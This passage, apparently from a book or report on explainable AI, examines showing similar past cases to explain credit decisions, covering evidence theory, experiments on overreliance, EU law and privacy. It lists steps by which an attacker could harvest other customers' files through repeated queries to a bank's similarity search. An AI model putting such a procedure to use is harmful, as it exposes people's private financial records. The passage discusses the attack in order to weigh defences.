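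Another difference favours the bank. In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) distinguish the generic hypothesis that a person commits a burglary at some point from the specific hypothesis that he committed this one. Suppose that people with earlier convictions commit 80 per cent of an area's burglaries but make up 1 per cent of its population. An earlier conviction then multiplies the odds of the generic hypothesis by about 80. To assess the specific hypothesis, the court would need to know how often people with convictions commit burglaries like this one, for example in daylight, in a wealthy street and with sophisticated lock-picking. Nobody has that figure, so Di Bello and colleagues regard the value of the evidence as unknown.

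They expect less resistance to such evidence when a decision concerns general risk, as when a judge assesses whether a defendant might reoffend before trial. Loan default is this kind of risk, since the bank wants to know whether the applicant will fail to repay at all, whatever the date or reason. Similar past cases therefore suit that question much better than an accusation. If the officer suspected the applicant of forging her payslip, the fact that seven of ten similar applicants had forged theirs would be weak evidence about whether this payslip was genuine. The reference class problem remains, though, because the officer still has to choose the group from which she estimates the general risk.

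### Individual justice and the officer's judgment

Some people object to judging anyone by a group, however accurate the result. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) calls the ideal behind this objection individual justice. It requires a decision-maker to assess people on their own qualities and circumstances rather than by generalisations about others. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

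Individual justice differs from what computer scientists call individual fairness, the rule that a model should treat similar people similarly. Binns points out that a model can follow this rule perfectly and still fail to meet the standard of individual justice. It gives everyone with the same features the same result, based on what earlier people with those features did. By the standard of individual justice, ten perfectly matched cases would justify a decision no better than ten poorly matched ones.

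Binns sees individual justice as one reason to keep a person involved in automated decisions. A reviewer may be able to look at information the model lacks and consider mitigating circumstances that it can't, though Binns refers to other work of his that assesses such claims sceptically. The officer who discovered the permanent contract did use information the model lacked, but she then relied on the record of four other people, so she was still judging the applicant by a group, even if it fitted her better. The officer would come closer to individual justice if she asked why the applicant had been in her job for only two years and learned that the applicant had left her previous job to care for a sick parent. Even then, the officer would need some general knowledge of how people in that position manage their debts.

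Judging cases individually isn't always more accurate. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* considers a ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep it quiet. The ban also keeps out silent bicycles, but guards who judged every vehicle by its noise might make more mistakes than if they enforced the ban. Loan officers who look for exceptions in every file might also find them mainly for applicants they like. By contrast, *Right to Be an Exception* argues that a good average result does not justify treating the few exceptions badly, and that people should have a basis for contesting such decisions, which would shift some of the burden of proof to the decision-maker. That seems reasonable where the officer can verify the exceptional fact, as she can with a contract. It is harder to apply when an applicant's only argument is that she differs from the others in some way that no document records.

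### Weak evidence for a strong claim

Dodge uses the idea of a burden of proof against case-based explanation itself. He objects that it offers weak evidence for a strong claim, and he illustrates the gap with a scale of legal standards. From lowest to highest, they are:

1. mere speculation
2. reasonable suspicion
3. probable cause
4. preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not)
5. clear and convincing evidence
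6. proof beyond a reasonable doubt
7. absolute certainty

He doesn't say which standard an explanation should meet, only that speculation isn't enough and certainty isn't possible. He adds that supporting a general claim with examples is a known fallacy called "proof by example". A few counterexamples don't refute a model either, because even a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time gets some cases wrong.

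He also argues that past cases describe a decision without justifying it. According to an old story, when asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton answered, "That's where the money is." His answer is a fact about banks. "I wanted the money" would have revealed his reasoning, and to justify the robberies he would have had to show that wanting to rob banks was good. Seven past defaults are likewise a fact about the applicant's surroundings.

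Dodge is right that ten cases can't establish a claim as strong as the system being fit for its purpose, but the officer is reviewing only one loan. Seven defaults in ten cases suggest that this applicant will more likely than not default, but they don't establish it securely, since the interval starts at 40 per cent. The same cases support reasonably well the weaker claim that her risk exceeds the bank's limit of 20 per cent. They no longer do once the officer learns about the permanent contract, because one default in four cases is compatible with either decision.

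Most of these objections apply equally to other explanations of the same recommendation. The model counted the applicant's two years in the job against her because past borrowers with short service often defaulted, so a feature attribution also depends on what other people did. The attribution isn't sensitive in Enoch and colleagues' sense, because she would still have two years in the job if she were going to repay. It conflicts with individual justice as much as a list of neighbours does, though less visibly.

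The small sample is a problem mainly for the ten cases. A model trained on 50,000 files draws on all of them, including those of people who resemble the applicant in only one respect, and the ten cases are a very small part of that evidence. The bank could check an estimated risk of 60 per cent against the default rate among all borrowers who had received a similar estimate. If 1,160 of 2,000 had defaulted, the interval would run from 56 to 60 per cent. But the 2,000 would include people with temporary and permanent contracts, so the figure would be just as uncertain a guide to an applicant if the model had not used contract type. The officer learned about the contracts only by opening the ten files.

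## Experiments on catching wrong advice

Opening the ten files is worthwhile only if it helps the loan officer make better decisions. Suppose 80 of every 100 recommendations from the bank's system are right. An officer who accepts all 100 makes 80 right decisions without reviewing anything. To do better, she has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones.

An explanation that just makes every recommendation more convincing will lead people to accept more advice, both right and wrong. Experiments therefore need to measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance.

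Ratings of trust can't replace these measurements. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, without checking whether it is right.

For a long time, few researchers tested similar cases in this way. Dodge cites a survey in which fewer than five of 1,102 papers on explaining models by examples had adequately tested the examples on users.

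### Examples in which the advice was right

The main negative result comes from an experiment on insulin doses. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having it and choose whether to take more or less insulin than usual. Each situation listed three facts, such as the temperature, the exercise planned and the hours slept. An invented system gave advice that was right two thirds of the time. Participants made 18 practice decisions, learning after each one whether they had been right, and then made 30 scored decisions.

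One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule, for example that the system would have advised a normal dose if the temperature had been above 30 degrees. The third group saw the advice and two earlier situations. In one, the weather had been similar and the same advice had proved correct. In the other, it had been hotter and different advice had proved correct.

Both explanations made people follow the advice more often. The effect was clearer for examples than for rules, although the two groups did not differ significantly. Neither explanation significantly increased the number of right decisions.

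Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that the explanations persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong. They counted how often people followed any advice, not wrong advice specifically, but their results support the conclusion because people followed more advice without making more right decisions. If people follow four more recommendations and make no more right decisions, two of the four must have been wrong, since following a right recommendation adds a right decision and following a wrong one removes one.

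Each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The group with examples made slightly more right decisions than the others, though the difference may be due to chance. Dodge's summary, that the examples had essentially no effect apart from misleading people, is therefore a little too strong.

A companion experiment tested whether 45 other people understood the system. Participants had to predict its advice in 30 new situations and name the fact that determined it. Explanations that gave rules made them better at naming that fact, but explanations that gave examples did not. Neither kind improved their predictions, and how well people thought they understood the system was unrelated to how well they predicted its advice.

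The choice of examples probably explains much of their persuasive effect. The system's mistakes came from wrong thresholds, such as recommending a higher dose only above 31 degrees when the correct limit was 26. But both examples always showed cases where the advice had been correct, so people could not learn from them that the system sometimes failed. A bank would do the same if it showed the officer one past applicant it had rightly refused and another it had rightly approved.

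### Examples that include the model's mistakes

The main positive result comes from an experiment in which the examples could reveal mistakes. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) recruited 26 people, mostly from technology companies and universities. Half judged from a short profile whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five.

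Each participant made 16 decisions alone and then made the same 16 again with a model's prediction, which was right in ten cases and wrong in six. Participants also saw a feature attribution for half of these decisions and the two nearest neighbours from the training data for the other half. Each neighbour was shown with its true answer and the model's prediction for it, so participants could see whether the model had been wrong about similar people.

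The counts for the two tasks add up to the following numbers of right decisions:

| | Alone | With feature attribution | With two similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 183 of 260 (70%) | 114 of 130 (88%) | 114 of 130 (88%) |
| Model wrong | 69 of 156 (44%) | 16 of 78 (21%) | 34 of 78 (44%) |

When the model was right, people reached the right answer equally often with either explanation. When it was wrong, they did much worse with feature attributions than alone, but about as well with similar cases as alone. Overall, participants with similar cases were right 71 per cent of the time in both tasks, compared with 60 to 61 per cent for people alone and 62.5 per cent for the model alone on these examples. They did more than copy the true answers of the similar cases, which would have been right 63 per cent of the time for incomes and 60 per cent for biographies.

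Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud and identified three ways in which they came to reject a prediction:

- They had a strong opinion of their own. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored the model.
- They knew something about the features. One saw that a biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did those of the two neighbours, who were both professors. He or she correctly rejected the model's answer, "teacher".
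- They saw a sign that the model was unreliable, most often that it had been wrong about both neighbours.

Feature attributions interfered with how participants formed their own opinions. Coloured highlights drew their attention to particular words before they had read the whole biography, and participants who couldn't judge whether a feature deserved its weight tended to defer to the model. With similar cases, participants could form an opinion about the person first and look at the cases afterwards.

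The third of these routes seems to have mattered most. The 78 wrong predictions that came with similar cases can be divided by how the model had done on the two neighbours:

| Model's predictions for the neighbours | Wrong predictions shown | Right decisions alone | Right decisions with the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 13 | 9 |

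People improved only when the model had been wrong about both neighbours. This never happened in the 130 cases where the model's prediction was right, so it was a reliable warning, but it accompanied fewer than a third of the wrong predictions. With the other wrong predictions, people did worse than they had alone. If the model had been right about both neighbours, seeing them gave people a reason to believe a wrong prediction. The numbers are small, and each participant made several decisions, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

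The experiment has other limits. No participant saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that similar cases reduce overreliance compared with the prediction alone. Thinking aloud may have made participants more careful than usual, and 42 per cent of them considered themselves experts in machine learning. Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory and advise readers to look at the trends.

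They also suggest why an earlier study by Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples over feature attributions. Like the insulin experiment, that study showed only examples that the model had classified correctly, so participants had no sign of its mistakes.

### Similar images without their labels

A larger experiment supports this explanation. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people, most of them psychology students or crowdworkers, to identify the bird species in 12 photographs. Participants had a reference picture of each species. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photographs.

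One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw a heatmap (a feature attribution that colours the important parts of an image), the two most similar training images, or both. The researchers recorded each person's first answer, so they could distinguish people who changed their answer to match the AI's from people who already agreed with it.

| Explanation | Changed a wrong answer after right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
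|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 89% | 67% |
| Heatmap | 33% | 84% | 66% |
| Similar images | 49% | 79% | 65% |
| Both | 50% | 73% | 63% |

People who saw similar images moved towards the AI's suggestion whether it was right or wrong. They corrected more of their own mistakes but also gave up more right answers, and their final accuracy was no better than with the suggestion alone. Individual scores varied widely, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

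Casolin and colleagues deliberately left out the species of the similar birds and the AI's predictions for them, because heatmaps contain no such information. This made the comparison with heatmaps fairer, but it removed what had helped Chen and colleagues' participants most. Two unlabelled birds that look like the one in the photograph make the AI's suggestion seem better supported, but they don't show whether the AI identified either of them correctly.

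Earlier results with images are also mixed. Casolin and colleagues cite a study by Humer and others in which examples helped people identify wrong advice, and one by Morrison and others in which examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were especially deceptive. People may have used the disagreement as a quick test of whether to trust the AI, without checking the suggestion itself.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with the nearest training images on photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. Overall, heatmaps were no more effective than the nearest training images. For dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, people using heatmaps did worse than the AI alone. These results count against heatmaps but don't establish that similar images are effective.

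Nguyen and colleagues also found that the usual automatic scores for heatmaps poorly predicted how well people performed with them. The same may be true of automatic scores for similar cases. Kenny and Keane's twin system, for instance, retrieved neighbours that agreed with the network's answer 99 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show that the neighbours would help anyone notice a wrong answer.

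### Typical examples and close examples

Ford and Keane tested whether the nearest cases are the best ones for finding mistakes. In their study of a network's readings of Kannada digits, described earlier, one group saw typical examples and the other saw nearest neighbours. Ford and Keane chose the typical examples in four steps:

1. For each digit, they used LIME, a feature-attribution method, to find the patches that mattered most in 1,000 training images, and kept the patches that recurred.
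2. They tested how much each patch contributed to the network's confidence across the whole class, and kept at most seven patches that mattered and didn't duplicate each other.
3. They made a prototype of each digit by taking the median value of every pixel across its training images.
4. They compared the training images of the predicted digit with its prototype and showed the three that differed least in the chosen patches.

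The score in the last step is

L = Σ ‖ Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P) ‖²

N is a training image, P is the prototype and Mᵢ is a mask that keeps only the pixels in patch *i*. The formula squares the differences between the pixels of N and P in each patch, adds them up over all the patches and multiplies the total by a constant, which was set to 1. A low score means that the image is a typical example of its digit.

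The formula does not include the image that the participant has to judge. That image affects the choice of examples only through the network's classification, which determines which digit's prototype to use. If the method ranks every training image of that digit, as Ford and Keane describe, any two images that the network classifies as the same digit will get the same three examples.

The 98 participants, all native English speakers, rated 36 readings, half of them wrong, on a five-point scale from incorrect to correct.

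| | Typical examples | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong readings | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Average rating of right readings | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Readings judged correctly | 70% | 65% |
| Readings judged incorrectly | 17% | 21% |
| Time per image | 12.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Average distance from the image being judged | 6.87 | 4.92 |
| Average distance from the digit's prototype | 4.14 | 5.55 |

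Both groups could usually tell right readings from wrong ones, but the group shown typical examples did so slightly better and faster. That group became more suspicious of wrong readings but not of right ones. An explanation that only made people more sceptical in general would have lowered their ratings of both.

This result complicates Fresz and colleagues' objection that similar cases can be too unspecific to the decision. The typical examples were less specific than the nearest neighbours, since they would suit any image that the network read as the same digit, but they were more useful for checking its reading of a particular image. This is probably because participants had to judge whether an unfamiliar shape belonged to a class, so they needed to know what the class normally looks like. A misread digit's nearest neighbours can hide its mismatch with the class, as in the earlier example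 of the 6 that a network took for a 0.

Similarly, people in the butterfly experiment by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, did better with random examples than with the nearest ones in the network's representation.

It's less clear whether typical examples would help the loan officer. Someone who compares a 6 misread as a 0 with three ordinary zeros can see the difference. But an applicant can resemble typical defaulters and still repay, because past defaulters and past repayers often have the same income and length of service. The officer might learn from three typical defaulters that the applicant is an unusual candidate for refusal, but couldn't tell from them that refusing her would be a mistake.

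The study also had no group without examples, so it shows that typical examples were better than nearest neighbours but can't show whether either was better than no examples. Ford and Keane used one collection of clean, centred digits, and the answers had no consequences.

### Explanations that people prefer

Ford and Keane's two groups gave similar ratings for how helpful the examples were and how much they trusted the system, although one group found more mistakes. Both groups rated the examples less helpful for wrong readings (3.1 to 3.3 out of 5) than for right ones (4.3 to 4.4). People seem to value an explanation most when it confirms the answer, even though a reviewer has less need of it then.

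Eleven of Chen and colleagues' participants preferred feature attributions, ten preferred similar cases and five had no preference. Of the 11 who preferred feature attributions, seven had made better decisions with similar cases. Some of them liked the highlights because they saved time.

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, studied how to present a past case. Their system predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and explained the prediction by the most similar person in a set of 85. Each of the 89 participants saw 12 predictions, about half of them wrong, and wasn't told which. They saw each of four presentations three times:

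- the most similar case alone
- that case with a table of similarities and differences
- that case with the same comparison in words
- that case with a counterexample, the most similar person with the opposite result

After each prediction, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation gave good information about how the system made decisions, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future.

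The counterexample received the lowest ratings on all three questions, about 0.3 to 0.4 points below the table. This surprised Gates and colleagues, who had expected the counterexample to help people see how far the similar case applied. The other three presentations did not differ significantly from one another.

Lower ratings may be a good sign for catching wrong advice. Half of the predictions were wrong, so participants had good reason not to be convinced. A counterexample shows that someone very similar had the opposite result, which should reduce confidence in a doubtful prediction. But Gates and colleagues didn't ask participants to accept or reject the predictions, so it is unclear whether the counterexample helped them tell wrong predictions from right ones or only made them doubt predictions in general. A bank that chose its explanations by these ratings might remove the information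 that would have stopped an officer from making a mistake.

Gates and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Doyle and others on whether to admit patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, to hospital. Counterexamples made little difference overall, but they were useful when participants thought the recommendation was wrong, which is also when the officer would need one.

### Reviewers who don't read the explanation

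An online study suggests that many people hardly look at the explanation, although most of these experiments assume that they do. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw a feature attribution, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

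In one task, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Only 13 per cent of participants shown it obeyed, which suggests that most of the others hadn't read it, though some may have noticed it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. In 45 per cent of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The AI still improved their accuracy, from 65.5 per cent on the first choice to 72.3 per cent on the final one, almost the same as the AI's own 73 per cent. Spillner and colleagues also found that people spent only about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. That is reasonable when both are right, but it means people also look less carefully when both have made the same mistake.

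Similar cases can sometimes help people notice that they and the model are both wrong. In a study by Chen and colleagues, when participants had been wrong on their own and the model was also wrong, they reached the right answer in 10 of 40 decisions with similar cases, but only 3 of 47 with feature attributions. However, they were thinking aloud while a researcher watched. An officer who spends five seconds on ten past applicants is unlikely to notice that the model was wrong about several of them.

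Casolin and colleagues cite five studies by Vasconcelos and others that treat checking the AI as a trade-off between effort and reward. People checked the AI more often when the explanation was easy to use and when a right answer earned them more. The officer has more reason to be careful than someone who earns five cents for each correctly identified bird, but she also has much more to read, especially if she opens the files.

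### Results from 2026

Two experiments from 2026 tested other kinds of explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased the acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People rejected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Written explanations, like similar cases, can therefore make people more likely to accept right advice without helping them to recognise wrong advice.

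*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from fact-checking. Its explanations picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how each contributed to the AI's verdict. People did not overrely on the AI more with these explanations than with no explanation, possibly because they could spot inconsistencies in the evidence. This supports the argument that past cases are useful because a reviewer can inspect them. But the paper also warns that selectively chosen evidence could be highly persuasive, which seems to have happened with the insulin examples.

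Small samples are a problem throughout this research, and some researchers hope that language models can help. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues' income task, to test whether they would rank the explanations as people had. The rankings tended to agree, although the agreement was uncertain for some models and tasks. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such simulations to supplement tests on people, not replace them. Only 13 people did the original income task, so a model that reproduces their ranking may be reproducing a chance result.

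### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they seem to. Examples led people to follow wrong advice when every example showed the system being right, as in the insulin experiment, or when the examples gave no sign of whether it had been right, as with the birds. Examples worked better when people could compare the model's earlier predictions with the truth. No experiment has varied only this, so it is the most plausible explanation for the different results but unproven.

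The bank's screen is somewhere in between. It shows that seven of the ten applicants defaulted and three repaid, but not what the system had predicted for each of them. If the system had predicted default for all three who repaid, the officer would have a reason to doubt its refusal of the present applicant, but she couldn't see that from the outcomes alone.

How often the advice is wrong also matters. In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong between a third and half of the time, partly because researchers need enough mistakes to study. Chen and colleagues' models were normally right about 81 per cent of the time on incomes and 75 per cent on biographies. With models that accurate, people shown similar cases would have been right about 81 and 76 per cent of the time, practically the same as if they had accepted every prediction. This assumes they would have accepted right predictions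 and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as in the experiment.

The advantage over the model alone therefore came largely from the high share of wrong predictions. With a more accurate model, most of the recommendations a reviewer sees are right, and every right one she rejects is an error. People might trust such a model more, in which case they would reject fewer right recommendations but probably also miss more wrong ones.

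The tasks differ in what people can check. Anyone can compare the shapes of two digits, and most adults have some idea of what an engineer earns. The insulin system followed arbitrary thresholds that participants could learn only from practice. Loan decisions are probably closest to the income task, since the officer can read the labelled figures and has some experience of what they mean. But unlike someone guessing an existing income, the officer has to predict a future default, which may depend on events that nobody can foresee.

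Expertise could change the results in either direction. In Chen and colleagues' study, the five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8 to 52.5 per cent with similar cases, perhaps because they could notice the model's mistakes without knowing much about the subject. Experts can draw on more knowledge to reject bad advice, but they may also find it easier to explain away a case that contradicts them.

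There is little evidence to decide between these possibilities. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Casolin and colleagues report that Du and others, working in a clinical setting, found no significant difference between examples and feature attributions in how often people accepted recommendations, but acceptance alone doesn't show whether the recommendations were right. The pathologists who tested the image-search tool SMILY did not make significantly more accurate diagnoses with it. The results from students and crowdworkers therefore don't show how an experienced loan officer would use the ten cases when deciding on a real loan application.

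## What the affected person may see and thinks fair

A loan officer has to decide whether to accept a recommendation, but the applicant needs to find out whether the bank used the right facts about her, why it refused the loan and whether she has grounds to object. The records of ten past applicants on the officer's screen may not help her with any of this, and the bank may not be allowed to show them to her.

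### What the GDPR entitles her to know

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision (Article 22(3)).

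The affected person has to know something about a decision to contest it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

The loan officer's involvement may take the bank's refusal outside these rules. The decision isn't solely automated if she weighs the recommendation and decides for herself, but the bank will find it harder to argue that she does if she accepts every recommendation after a glance. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

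### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court and claimed a trade secret. It had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h), but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered the information sufficient. CK then sued the city.

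The Vienna court that heard this case appointed an expert to say what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

1. the personal data about CK that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
2. the mathematical formula behind the score
3. the value that the agency had given CK for each factor
4. the intervals within which different data received the same value, such as the limits of an age band

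CK also had to be able to check that this information was true. The expert therefore proposed that the agency give her a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers.

The Vienna court had reason to want such a check. The information CK had received, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court suspected that the agency had used a different calculation from the one it described.

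Suppose the agency told CK that her age, address and sex counted equally, and gave her a score of 80 out of 100. She finds 15 people on the list who match her on all three factors. If each of them scored 80, the agency's description fits its practice, and she can ask why a score of 80 led to a refusal. If they scored 35, the description is wrong.

The expert's list consists of other people's cases, but it is not a case-based explanation, because it would cover everyone scored in a certain period and not just people who resemble CK. It would contain the scores the agency assigned but not what happened afterwards. The expert could therefore use it to check whether the agency had applied one rule consistently, but not whether the rule was any good. For example, an agency that gave everyone in a poor district a low score would pass this check.

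By contrast, the seven defaults among the bank's ten cases are evidence about risk, but they don't show whether the bank treated the applicant as it treated others. She could check that to a limited extent if the bank also told her what its model had recommended in each case. She would still be relying on ten people picked by the bank's own search.

### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her see which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

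The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The bank could likewise tell the applicant that, under its points model, it would have approved the loan if she had been in her job three more years or earned €15,000 more.

CK was also entitled to see the credit profile that had led to the refusal. If it differed from the result the agency had given her, the agency had to explain why.

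The Court didn't discuss explanations by similar cases, but the bank's list would probably fail its standard if the applicant received nothing else. She couldn't learn from "Seven of ten similar applicants defaulted" which of her data counted or how the model used them. The bank would be in a better position if its model really decided by nearest neighbours, because it could then describe the procedure it actually applied. It could say that it had compared her income and length of service with those of past customers and refused the loan because most of the closest ten had defaulted.

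The judgment mentions examples once, when the Court cites official guidelines that recommend "real, tangible examples" for explaining the significance and consequences of the processing, not its logic. A bank could follow that advice by describing what usually happens to people with a certain score.

The Vienna court also asked what should happen if CK could verify the agency's information only by seeing data about other people, whom the GDPR protects too. It suggested that an authority or a court might examine those data on her behalf.

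The Court of Justice largely adopted this suggestion. A company that believes the information contains protected third-party data or trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

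The Court thus left open whether CK should receive the expert's list. The arrangement prevents a company from withholding the information simply by declaring it confidential, but it can be slow. When the Court gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years had passed since an Austrian court first found in CK's favour in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year.

### The right to explanation in the AI Act

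Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds a right that applies even when a decision is not solely automated. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system of a kind listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

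Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that Annex III covers the assessment of creditworthiness. The right could therefore apply to a refusal that a loan officer had reviewed. If the officer relied on the ten past cases, they were presumably part of the system's role, and the bank would have to mention them, though not necessarily show them to the applicant.

As of December 2026, it is uncertain whether she can use this right yet. The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) had announced to consumers for Article 86. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but only those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk shows, so according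 to the wording of the law it has applied since August.

Section 1 of Chapter III also contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to apply to. An applicant could reply that the legislators chose which parts to postpone and did not include Article 86. Neither reading is obviously wrong, and a court may have to choose between them.

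Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in use before the postponed rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) A private bank that keeps its present model unchanged could therefore stay outside the Act. According to an essay on the website of AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is likely to have a limited effect for other reasons. It covers only high-risk systems, and the similar right in the GDPR overshadows it.

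### The privacy of the people in the examples

Showing the applicant her nearest neighbours reveals other people's finances to her. The officer works for the bank, which already holds the files, but the applicant is an outsider who can repeat what she reads. Deleting B's name gives him little protection, because anyone who knows a man with an income of €52,000, two years in his job and debts of €60,000 can guess that he is B, and then learns that he defaulted.

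Searching for similar people increases this risk. If the bank's data include occupation and postcode, the applicant's nearest neighbours may be her colleagues or people on her street.

Someone could also collect the files deliberately. In 2019 Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed that an attacker can reconstruct significant parts of a training set from explanations that return influential training records. Minorities and unusual cases were especially exposed. This fits the earlier finding that plain influence scores return the same outliers for many different decisions. The man who earned €150,000 and defaulted would therefore appear in many people's explanations.

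An attack on the bank's similarity search could work like this:

1. The attacker applies for a loan with invented figures and saves the ten cases that come back.
2. He changes the figures a little, or copies them from one of the ten, and applies again.
3. He repeats this until he sees few new cases.

If each answer shows ten cases, an attacker needs to submit at least 5,000 applications to collect 50,000 files. Loan officers would notice that many, but they might go undetected in an automatic eligibility check on a website. Targeting one person takes far less effort. If the attacker enters what he knows about a colleague and the search returns an exact match, he has probably found the colleague's record and can see whether the loan was repaid.

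The bank can describe the cases less precisely. It might say only that B earned between €45,000 and €60,000, had been in the job for less than three years and defaulted. If 30 past customers fit that description, a reader can't tell which of them B is. But since all 30 defaulted, a reader who knows that B is among them still learns that he did. The vaguer description also keeps the applicant from seeing that B earned €12,000 more than she does and was deeply in debt, which she would need to know to argue that his case differs from hers.

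Counts reveal less than descriptions of individual customers, but they can still expose someone. If the bank reports seven defaults among ten similar customers one week and eight among eleven the next, anyone who knows which customer joined the group can infer that he defaulted. The bank can prevent this by rounding the figures or reporting only on large groups, but customers in larger groups resemble the applicant less.

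Synthetic cases avoid describing real people. A program learns the patterns in the bank's files and generates fictional customers with similar combinations of features. It has to be tested, because such programs can reproduce rare records almost exactly. A fictional customer can illustrate the kind of application the bank usually refuses, but can't serve as evidence, because the default never happened and there is no real file to check.

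It may be better to give different people different information. The officer can examine the real files, and so can a court in a dispute, while the applicant receives an explanation based on her own data, such as a counterfactual explanation, which doesn't require anyone else's file. But the applicant will never hear of B, so she must rely on the officer to notice that B's debts made him a poor comparison.

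### Which explanations people consider fair

People's sense of fairness is a separate matter from what the law lets them see. Two experiments compared case-based explanations with three others, which a refused loan applicant might read in roughly these forms:

| Explanation | What the applicant would read |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | Years in the job counted strongly against you, income slightly for you. |
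| Counterfactual | With three more years in the job, you would have got the loan. |
| Case-based | A past customer much like you defaulted. |
| Demographic | Of all customers with less than three years in their jobs, 30 per cent defaulted. |

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) began with interviews in which nineteen people in a British city each read 15 invented decisions and thought aloud about them. The decisions concerned loans, promotions, car insurance, frozen bank accounts and passengers removed from overbooked flights, and all went against the person affected. The car insurance example with a past customer called Claire comes from this study.

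Several participants objected to judging someone by comparison with just one other person. One said that an employee named Joel had performed badly, but this didn't mean Jing would. In another case, the same participant assumed that the system had looked at more people than the one it mentioned. Another participant pointed out that nobody knew why a past borrower, John, had failed to repay, and that he might have become terminally ill. Some participants liked counterfactual explanations because these suggested what to do next, such as asking for a smaller loan.

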